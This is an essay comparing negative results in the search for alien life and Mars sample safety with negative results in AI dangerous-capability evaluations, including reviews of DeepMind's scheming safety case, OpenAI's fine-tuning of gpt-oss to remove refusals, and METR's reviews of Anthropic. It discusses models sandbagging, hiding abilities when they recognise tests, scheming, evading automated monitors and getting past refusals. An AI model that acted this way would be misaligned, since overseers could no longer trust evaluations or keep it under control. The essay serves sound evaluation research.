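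Astronomers worry more about false positives than about missing life. When someone reports a possible sign of life, critics usually dispute it by proposing a lifeless cause. Researchers can use physics and chemistry to model what a lifeless planet might produce, but they know little about what alien life must do. Telescopes are also so expensive that a few strong candidates may be more useful than many doubtful ones. A single confirmed case would show which features of life on Earth are typical, and so help astronomers find life they had missed.

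A false alarm shows why scientists searching for extraterrestrial life are cautious. *The Way the World Searches for Extraterrestrial Life May Hold Back Discoveries* (Kluger, 2026) describes how NASA announced in 1996 that a Martian meteorite contained strong circumstantial evidence of ancient life. President Clinton held a press conference about it. Later experiments showed that geological processes could produce tiny structures like those in the meteorite.

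Suppose 100 of 1,000 planets have life and a method detects it on only 5% of those. Astronomers would miss about 95 inhabited planets but have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If the method also reported life on 5% of the 900 lifeless planets, about 45 of its 50 detections would be wrong. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm for every five real detections.

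A developer deciding whether to release one AI model can't rely on this argument. If the model has a dangerous capability, a test with a sensitivity of 5% has a 95% chance of missing it. Finding the same capability in a competitor's model would not make this one any safer. Assuming that life is common helps the argument for planets, but a similar assumption about AI makes a negative result less reliable, because the more common a capability is among similar models, the more likely a negative result is to be false.

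False positives are less of a worry in AI evaluation. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack, testers can read the transcript to check that it did not use an irrelevant shortcut. A false alarm may lead to a delay or unnecessary safeguards, which can be expensive, but the developer can usually reverse them. One of the premises does hold for AI, since evaluators who find a capability in one model know what to look for in the next. But this does not help people harmed by a model that the developer has already released.

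Arthur and colleagues also set limits on their argument. If wide searches found nothing, life might be rare or hard to detect, and astronomers would then need to reduce false negatives. In the solar system, where there are only a few places to look and spacecraft can land on some of them, they say scientists should be "extremely thorough" in avoiding false negatives. A single AI model is more like Mars than like the exoplanets, because evaluators have one object and can examine it closely.

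Even on Mars, however, missing life has not put people in danger. A false negative in the search for life only leaves us with the beliefs we already had. Ten Kate and colleagues suggest that false negatives get little attention from researchers because they "do not pose immediate risks". Kluger contrasts the search for life with epidemiology, where failing to detect a virus can lead to deaths.

Ten Kate and colleagues still see two possible harms, which Utrecht University describes as neglecting places that might have life and approving mining that destroys that life. In The Debrief's *There are Shortcomings in Recognizing the Existence of Life*, ten Kate says that if Mars has hidden life, a human crew would probably kill some of it without knowing. She thinks people have no right to do this, even by accident and even to single-celled organisms, but acknowledges that not everybody would agree.

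The first harm has a close counterpart in AI. A developer who believes a capability is absent may stop working on safeguards against it or on better tests for it. The second harm is quite different, because it would fall on the undetected organisms, whereas an undetected AI capability would harm people. Bringing living organisms from Mars to Earth would pose a danger more like the one in AI.

### What scientists would require before releasing Martian rock

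NASA's Perseverance rover landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in 2021 and has been collecting rock samples that scientists hope to study on Earth. Nobody has yet had to decide whether such samples are safe to release from a secure laboratory. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* that NASA ended its earlier plan to retrieve the rover's samples after the cost rose to $11 billion. The agency will begin a year-long study of alternatives in January 2027. China plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031.

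In 2022, a working group of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, published its *Sample Safety Assessment Framework* for deciding whether samples from Mars can be released from containment. Scientists looking for life usually start from the hypothesis that there is none and require strong evidence to reject it. Under the COSPAR framework, they start from the hypothesis that the samples contain Martian life and test whether they can rule it out. The starting hypothesis matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because scientists would then continue to assume there was no life under the usual approach but keep the samples in containment under COSPAR's. The framework covers whether Martian life is present rather than whether it is harmful, because the group thought it practically impossible to predict what unknown organisms would do on Earth.

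McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, propose a protocol for NASA and the European Space Agency that builds on this framework. They concluded that no practical test or series of tests could rule out extraterrestrial microbes, so they would treat any biosignature as a potential hazard unless it came from contamination on Earth.

The first of the protocol's three steps is to measure how much the rock varies within and between sample tubes, and to calculate how many pieces scientists need to test. If they test only a few, they could miss life that occupies a small part of the rock. But each sample weighs only about 10 to 25 grams, and testing uses up some of it. Suppose scientists could divide a sample into 100 pieces, five of which contain a detectable sign of life. They would have to test 45 pieces to have a 95% chance of including at least one of those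 five.

In the second step, scientists compare the organic molecules in the rock with an "abiotic baseline", the mixture they would expect without life. Life on Earth builds its large molecules from a fairly small set of components, while lifeless chemistry tends to produce a more varied mixture. Scientists can therefore look for an unusually narrow selection of molecules without assuming that Martian life uses DNA, though they still assume that it is probably based on carbon and has its own distinctive set of components.

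The third step begins only if the second finds evidence of life. Scientists hold the sample for review and try to work out whether the evidence is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or Earth. Ancient remains would not count as a hazard, because they almost certainly could not reproduce. To identify contamination, scientists can compare what they find with a record of the microbes in the rooms where engineers assembled the spacecraft. They may also sequence any DNA-like molecules or proteins directly. McDonnell and colleagues advise against the common method of copying DNA many times before reading it, because copying could multiply contamination from Earth and might not work on Martian molecules.

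They also don't rely on trying to grow organisms from the samples. Only some of the microbes living in Earth's soil will grow in a laboratory, and scientists would know even less about what a Martian microbe needs. Failing to grow anything would therefore be weak evidence that the samples contain no life, much as an AI model's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the capability when evaluators have given it the wrong tools.

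Under the protocol, all unsterilised samples stay in containment until the tests are complete and the evidence that there is no hazard reaches a statistical threshold. McDonnell and colleagues do not give a number for the threshold, which depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. They would use a Bayesian method to combine the test results with what scientists already know about Mars.

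A sample with no sign of life in the second step never reaches the third, so the whole protocol can't be more sensitive than the second step, which could miss life that is very sparse or has unfamiliar chemistry. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that instruments may need to detect as little as half a trillionth of a gram of DNA in a gram of rock, and they list detection limits in such samples as a subject for further research.

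This weakness is less serious for the Mars samples because there is little reason to expect living organisms in them. The surface of Jezero Crater is dry, cold and exposed to intense radiation, so McDonnell and colleagues consider the risk low, though not zero. If the probability of living organisms in a sample were one in a million, a negative result from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and no false positives would lower it to about one in ten million. A negative result from an equally accurate test for a dangerous AI capability would lower a 30% probability to only about 4%. An AI developer who copied the Mars protocol would need far more sensitive tests to reach the same level of safety.

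AI developers also have no equivalent of sterilisation, which could make a Martian sample safe even if nobody learned whether it had contained life. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get past refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can try to remove them with further training.

### Planets do not hide from telescopes

A planet does not change its behaviour because an astronomer is looking at it. The main exception in the literature is the zoo hypothesis, the idea that alien civilisations know about us and avoid being noticed, as if Earth were a nature reserve.

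*A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets* (2016) describes how a civilisation could hide the signs of life on its planet. When a planet passes in front of its star, gases in its atmosphere absorb particular colours of starlight, so astronomers can identify the gases from the colours that are missing. A civilisation could use lasers to replace the missing colours. It could also hide the whole atmosphere, making the planet look like a dead rock.

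Hiding only the atmosphere would take much less power than hiding the planet itself, and it would be less suspicious. Astronomers can detect a planet from the way its gravity moves its star, so they might notice if it failed to appear when it should have crossed the star. If the civilisation hid only the atmosphere, the observations would agree and suggest a lifeless planet.

Astronomers have no evidence that extraterrestrials hide from them, and they can ignore the possibility when they search for microbes. AI evaluators can't rule out hiding as easily, because the test is part of the model's input. There is little evidence that models hide abilities unless researchers tell or train them to, but evaluators should be careful about assuming that a test's sensitivity will stay the same as models improve.

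A larger biosphere is usually easier to detect. More capable AI models also tend to get higher scores, but they may be better at recognising tests and choosing how to respond to them. If a model began to hide its abilities, evaluators could become less likely to detect a capability as it became more dangerous. Their success with weaker models would then give them false confidence.

*Deconstructing Alien Hunting* points out that any estimate of a search's sensitivity depends on assumptions about the "abilities, agency and appearance" of alien life, which nobody can check before finding some. AI evaluators have to make similar assumptions about a model, but they can check some of them, for instance by measuring how well it distinguishes tests from real use or whether it can deliberately get a particular score. If it can't do either even when asked, they have some reason to think that it isn't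 strategically hiding a capability.

### Evaluators can experiment on what they study

Astronomers who find nothing in a planet's spectrum can observe it for longer or build a bigger telescope, but they can't add nutrients to its oceans to see whether anything grows. Evaluators can make many copies of an AI model, run them from the same starting point and change one condition at a time. With enough access, they can also examine its internal activity and train it to do better. Scientists with a Martian rock would be in between, since they could experiment on it but would have only a few grams.

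Researchers can discover a faulty test much sooner when they are studying an AI system than when they are studying another planet. It took 32 years and another spacecraft to discover the salt that may have ruined Viking's search for organic matter. Turtayev and colleagues saw from the logs of a hacking test that the model was running out of commands, and they built a much better set-up within a few weeks.

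We should therefore expect stronger evidence from a developer than an astronomer can provide. An astronomer may be unable to find out how often a method misses life. A developer can often estimate how often a test misses a capability, and if it hasn't tried, the difficulty of the problem is only a partial excuse. Outside evaluators are less able to make this estimate when the developer won't let them train the model or turn off its filters.

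Evaluators have one disadvantage that their access to the model can't remove. Astronomers can observe what they want to know about, which is the planet as it is (or was when the light left it), but evaluators want to know what people will do with a model after its release. They can study the model in great detail and still not know what tools an attacker will give it or how many times the attacker will try.

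### One inhabited planet and many earlier models

Astronomers know of only one inhabited planet, so they can't tell which features of life on Earth are typical and which are accidents. This is why Arthur and colleagues think a second example would be so valuable. AI evaluators, by contrast, have tested many models, and new models often resemble earlier ones. Evaluators can therefore use past trends to estimate what a new model will be able to do, and investigate if it scores surprisingly far below that estimate.

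Those trends can also make a negative result less reassuring. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and no false positives. If evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model has some capability, a negative result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they think the chance is 60% because the previous model came close to having the capability, the same result lowers it only to 23%. The chance can also rise quickly between models. OpenAI, for instance, ruled out its Critical level of hacking ability for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached it.

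Astronomers know some things about life's limits that have no good equivalent in AI. Arthur and colleagues suggest that an extremely hot or cold surface, or an atmosphere in chemical equilibrium, could be evidence against life. They think Venus's extreme heat and harsh chemistry still suggest that it is uninhabited, despite the reported phosphine. This evidence does not depend on how well anyone has searched for organisms there.

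An AI developer can argue that a very small model with little training lacks a dangerous capability, because comparable models have never come close to it. The argument is much weaker for a leading model. Nobody has a theory of AI that rules out a particular skill the way chemistry rules out liquid water on the surface of Venus.

### Degrees of capability and changes after a test

A planet either has life or does not, but an AI model can be slightly or extremely good at hacking. The sensitivity of a capability test therefore depends on how capable the model is. In 30 independent attempts at a task, a model with a true success rate of 1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is 79% if the rate is 5% and 99.9% if it is 20%. A test that reliably detects strong hacking ability can therefore still miss a model just above a low threshold.

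Even a small amount of life would answer the astronomers' question of whether a planet has any, though sparse life is harder to detect than abundant life. A small amount would also matter for the safety of a Martian sample, since a few living cells might multiply. With AI, someone has to decide how much of a capability is dangerous, and a model slightly below that level may be almost as harmful as one slightly above it.

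Degrees of capability can also help evaluators, because a model that completes half of a simulated attack provides a warning that a count of complete successes would not show. If scores on the intermediate steps rise from one model to the next, evaluators can prepare for a complete success before they see one. A survey that finds no life on 25 planets gives astronomers no similar sign that they are close to finding it.

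A negative result also goes out of date much faster in AI, where developers and users keep improving models after a test. Scientists may reinterpret old observations of a planet, as they did with Viking's, but the planet will hardly have changed. A developer that has published an AI model's weights can't take them back when somebody discovers a capability that the tests missed.

### Which lessons carry over?

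The mathematics of negative results carries over completely from planets to AI models, because a likelihood ratio works the same way for both. The practice of claiming only what the search could have shown also carries over. Checking each step at which a sign could have been lost is worthwhile for AI too, but evaluators have to consider that the model itself may have caused the loss.

Astronomers' estimates of sensitivity do not apply to AI evaluations. The fraction of Earth's history during which a telescope could have detected life cannot be used to estimate how often a hacking test misses a capable model. Evaluators have to measure that rate on AI models, and measure it again when the models change in ways that might affect the test.

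Arthur and colleagues tolerate false negatives, which is reasonable for some AI research but not for release decisions. A researcher who wants to know whether any current model can do a task is much like an astronomer looking for the first inhabited planet. One clear success would answer the question, even if the test missed the ability in most of the models that had it. But a developer who wants to know whether one particular model is safe to release can't make up for a missed ability by testing other models.

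For that decision, the Mars framework is a better guide than a survey of exoplanets. A developer can start by assuming that the model has the dangerous capability and restrict access while the evidence is inconclusive. But the Mars protocol's imperfect tests are acceptable only because the initial probability of life is low, and the developer can't assume a similarly low probability for the capability. It would therefore need more sensitive tests, and it has a much better chance of developing them than an astronomer does because it can copy, retrain and inspect the model.

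## What must be shown before a negative evaluation counts?

If a developer starts by assuming that a model has a dangerous capability, as the Mars framework assumes that samples contain life, it needs to know what evidence would justify dropping that assumption. AI companies have no agreed standard for this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify. But past failures of AI evaluations and searches for life suggest eight conditions that a negative result should meet. A result that fails one of them may still support a smaller claim.

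### A narrow claim, a margin and an expiry date

A developer should say which version of a model it tested, with what tools, for use in what setting, and how long the conclusion should hold. For example, it might claim that the March version, with a command line, web search and 50 million tokens per attempt, can't break into a small company's network without human help, and that no version released before October will be able to. That claim could be proved wrong, whereas a developer who says a model "lacks dangerous hacking skills" could always reply that a newly discovered skill wasn't dangerous. Outsiders can check this condition by asking the developer what result would change its mind. If it has no answer, the evaluation shows only that one version failed a particular set of tasks.

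The model should also score well below the level that would cause concern. The gap has to allow for attackers who get more out of the model than the evaluators did, and for improvements the developer makes before it tests again. Let T be the threshold score, S the measured score, g the most that better prompts, tools or training could plausibly add, and v the fastest plausible improvement per month. The number of months before the conclusion expires is then

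t = (T − S − g) / v

If the threshold is 60, a model scores 30, better tools could add 10 points, and models improve by 5 points a month, the result would last four months. If models improved twice as fast, it would last two months. If better tools could add 30 points, the result would be out of date on the day of the test, and the developer should say that it can't rule the capability out.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic may have misjudged a margin of this sort. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's June progress report (METR (2026)) also favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over one-off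 assessments at each release. Regular assessments would help enforce an expiry date, because a conclusion would lapse unless somebody renewed it.

### A test that would have found the capability

Evaluators can show that a test is sensitive by running the whole test on a positive control, such as a model trained to hide a known skill. If they have no such model, a human expert can at least show that the tasks are solvable. Without either, the developer can't expect sceptics to accept its own estimate of the test's sensitivity.

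The evaluators must also try at least as hard as the people who are likely to use the model. They can list the money, time, software and training methods those people will have, and check whether the model's score has stopped rising as they add more of each. If some attackers can use more tokens than the evaluators did, the result is evidence only about attackers who can't. That might be enough for a model that people can use only through a service with a spending limit, but not for one that anybody can download.

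A model may also deliberately underperform. The auditing game suggests that the best available check is to train the model on a few correct examples of the same task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two other checks METR used on OpenAI's GPT-5. In the first, an AI system read the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The AI system detected many cases of cheating, so it could notice some kinds of misbehaviour, but this method works only if a model writes down the relevant reasoning. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though this check depends on the developer answering accurately.

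Evaluators should also measure what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If they check for neither invariance nor hidden ability, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Tasks that a dangerous model should find easy

A model's failure on a task is more informative if the task is much easier than causing the harm. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. They have a hard test, which 40% of models with that ability pass and no others do. They also have an easy test, which 98% of models with the ability pass, and so do half of those without it.

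If the model fails the hard test, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 and the probability falls only to 20%. If it fails the easy test, the ratio is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the probability falls to 2%. But if it passes the easy test, the probability rises to 46%. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot from an easy test even though it often gives false alarms, as long as they treat a pass as a reason to investigate further.

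This works only if causing the harm requires the skill in the test. Evaluators can check by asking experts to find a route to the harm that doesn't require that skill. If the experts find one, the model's failure is evidence that it can't use the route that requires the skill, but little evidence about the others.

### Enough trials and a second kind of evidence

Developers should report how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and how independent the attempts were, so that readers can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If a developer says only that a model "did not reach the threshold", readers don't know whether it failed 10 times or 10,000.

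Since more trials can't correct a fault that affects all of them, at least one piece of evidence should come from a different method. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployments, and adversarial auditing, in which people try to find problems. These methods measure what models tend to do, but developers could combine methods in the same way to assess what models can do. If a capability never appears in tests, in training or in real use, a flaw in the tests alone can't explain its absence.

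METR counts "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources on what AI can do. An absence of incidents is a non-detection, so it needs the same scrutiny as a test that finds no capability. If a model can hack but nobody has tried to use it for hacking, months without an attack are no evidence that it can't. The absence is much more informative if many people have tried and somebody would have noticed if they had succeeded.

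### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used negative test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument's main attraction is that it would hold even if the model had harmful goals, so the developer would not have to prove that the model had none.

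*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* divides DeepMind's argument into two claims. The first is that a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. If the first claim is true, DeepMind only has to show that one ability is missing.

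DeepMind bases the high standard for stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasons that companies' ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging them, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to succeed.

DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short. One stealth task required the model to find an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done. Another required it to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor would miss it. The model did poorly on both and generally failed the situational awareness tasks. The results were less reassuring on a task about sabotaging human decisions, where current models swayed people 35 to 56% of the time without being detected.

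Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether they would be more likely to see it if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which is the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio. They did not publish numbers because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They judged claims about the tests more favourably than claims about what the model could do in real use.

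| DeepMind's claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

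The ratings are weak partly because there were fewer separate tests than it seemed. In nine of the 11 situational awareness tasks, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the 11 tasks as about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could also fail these tasks because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. The reviewers think only two of the five stealth evaluations meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, and that two others count weakly against it.

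The reviewers also object that DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, in single sessions. In real use, a model may have a memory, more tools and documents about the company, which could give it the awareness it lacked in the tests. It might also get past human reviewers through a series of harmless-looking actions, none of which requires much stealth.

The reviewers list 20 objections to the argument's logic and credit DeepMind with having already raised ten. DeepMind had warned that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that it had few human results for comparison, and that the model might have deliberately underperformed or recognised the tests. It had also noted that AI systems work faster than people and may get weaker oversight. The reviewers call the argument unusually explicit for a public safety case, but they fault DeepMind for not estimating these risks or explaining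 why they were acceptable.

DeepMind's warning that the tests might be too hard is particularly important, because if even a model capable of dangerous scheming would probably fail them, Gemini's failures are weak evidence that it is safe. DeepMind could have strengthened the argument by using easier tasks or by running the same tests on a model it had trained to be stealthy.

Some of the reviewers' own standards are impossible to meet. They complain that DeepMind didn't prove that the model wasn't sandbagging, but no existing method could prove that. They also cite industries with a risk of severe harm, which often have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure, so the reviewers are right to use the figure to argue that developers shouldn't rely on tests alone.

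The reviewers also dispute the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, causing an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The Knight Capital case doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires losses above $1 billion, and neither case involved deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent severe harm, and a scheming model might cause such harm in a way that looked like an honest mistake. If it could do so without great stealth, evidence that it lacks great stealth would not show that it was safe.

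The argument also lacked clear limits. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" or say whether "internal deployment" meant its own staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It expected the conclusion to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but did not say what change in capability would end that period sooner. Google had good reason to improve planning and awareness of context, because these make its products more useful.

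The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had relied on the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. It was valuable as research because it was detailed enough for others to find its weak points. But if Google did rely on it for the release, it supported only a claim about what the model did in a few specific tests.

### OpenAI's attempt to build the most dangerous version

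OpenAI tried much harder to bring out a model's abilities before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then trained the model, as such an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

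The planned release version of the model scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it for biology, after which it scored higher than the experts' baseline of about 20%. Treating the original zero as a measure of the model's ability would have been a serious mistake.

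For biology, the team also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialised problems. Its scores rose on many tests, but it still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team created extra training data for that skill. For hacking, the team trained it on 264 challenges. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it failed in all five simulated networks unless it received hints.

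The small improvement in hacking is useful evidence that the model had little hidden ability. Wallace and colleagues trained it both by trial and error and on successful attempts by a more capable model. Password-locked models often recover quickly when trained on correct examples, but none of the extra methods the team tried raised this model's hacking scores by more than four percentage points. The model also seemed to have ordinary weaknesses. In the logs, it misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon.

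Wallace and colleagues estimate that with more attempts, 367 per challenge, the model would solve 75% of the professional-level set. An attacker could easily make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but would risk being noticed doing so on someone else's live system.

The team then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its High risk level in both fields. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It did no better than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field.

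This comparison gives a clear reference point, but if OpenAI was wrong about o3, it could be wrong about gpt-oss too. The margin in biology may also have been thin, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High. In the simulated networks, o3 failed without hints as well, so OpenAI had no model as a positive control. It had no human results either, though the team expected that a professional could solve every network.

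Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other attackers might get more out of the model. Their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their supporting software was simple, and they did not try to restore the biological information that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. These limits matter especially for a model with public weights, because its developer can set an expiry date for the safety claim but can't withdraw the model when that date arrives.

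OpenAI based its decision both on the model's limited capability and on how little risk its release would add. The team found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. The second reason can hold even if the abilities themselves are dangerous. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each model was only slightly more capable than the last.

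OpenAI's study is much stronger evidence than DeepMind's about what determined people could do with the model. But it still measured performance on proxy tasks, and it left out AI self-improvement, one of the three risks OpenAI tracks, because the team thought the model was not close to the High level for that risk.

### Reviewers who doubted reassuring results

Developers can report many reassuring results without convincing outside reviewers that their tests were sensitive enough to find a problem. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers intend. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised a test. The assessment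 had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR concluded that other, similar behaviour might remain undiscovered.

METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This record is an example of a second kind of evidence, but it cannot justify releasing a model because it is only available after the release.

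In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

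The last point is the most serious, because if Anthropic's methods would have produced much the same findings had the risk been higher, the likelihood ratio of those findings is close to 1 and they are little evidence that the risk is low. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it doesn't show that the methods were insensitive. But Anthropic was responsible for showing that they were sensitive, and it had not convinced its reviewers.

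Jurkovic and colleagues were assessing how the models might behave, but their reassurance came mostly from the models' lack of capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on inability. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", but acknowledges that these might be stronger, and that the models might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A mistake in the capability tests could therefore also undermine the conclusion about misalignment.

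### When developers assume the capability is present

A developer that can't meet the conditions can act as if its model has the capability. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections, which included filters on weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

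The case for this rule is simple. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, L is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is their cost, the safeguards are worthwhile when

p × L > C

If a weak test leaves an 18% probability that the model has a dangerous capability, the safeguards are worth having whenever the harm they would prevent is more than about 5.6 times their cost. The harm from a biological weapon almost certainly exceeds that threshold.

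The safeguards still have drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate work by biologists and security researchers, and the filters on Claude Fable 5 made it harder for outside evaluators to tell which model they were testing. A developer that will apply the safeguards regardless of the test results also has less reason to find out whether they are necessary, so the public may never learn how capable the model was.

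The rule also does not remove the need for negative results. Anthropic still had to rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the next level of protection. It also had to test the safeguards, and a tester's failure to get past a filter is another negative result. The rule is harder to apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If OpenAI had been unable to rule out the High level for gpt-oss, the cautious choice would have been not to release it.

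The rule also needs a standard for ruling out a capability. No test can show with certainty that a model lacks a capability, so a developer that required certainty would have to apply its strictest safeguards to every model, including those that can barely write a working program.

### Can failure on an easy test set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can ever set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, but Wallace and colleagues treat some failures as very informative. They say that poor performance in their simulated networks is a "strong indicator" that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out cyberattacks by itself, though good performance would not show that it had reached the High level. Ho and Berg make a similar argument about biology tests.

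These views conflict less than they seem to, because a developer usually needs a probable limit rather than a certain one. A model that fails at a task much easier than causing the harm would have to improve a great deal to become dangerous.

Such improvements do happen. A better set-up let GPT-4o solve nearly all of the high-school hacking challenges that it had mostly failed before. Suppose that, because of a poor set-up, 40% of models capable of a serious cyberattack fail an easy test, along with 70% of other models. A failure then lowers the probability that a model is capable of such an attack from 30% to only about 20%, which is no more reassuring than failing the hard test in the earlier example. Failing an easy test is reassuring only when the evaluators have also made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

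The larger problem for the easy-test argument is that models keep passing the tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that none of the public models METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

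METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise. Its results also roughly fitted the trend set by earlier models, and Anthropic shared some further evidence of this.

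This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than failure on an easy test. Occasional mistakes show that a model is unreliable, which may not stop an attacker who can try again. A trend is a good guide to what the next model will probably do, but it would not reveal a jump in capability once test scores had reached their maximum. Passing the tests also makes it more likely that a model has the dangerous capability, so the developer loses its reassurance when it has more reason to worry.

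Evaluators can write harder tests, but keeping up with the models is difficult. METR reports that AI agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take people weeks. As the tasks get closer in difficulty to the harm, failing them becomes weaker evidence that a model can't cause it. A model that can't finish a month-long research project may still be able to carry out a cyberattack that takes a week.
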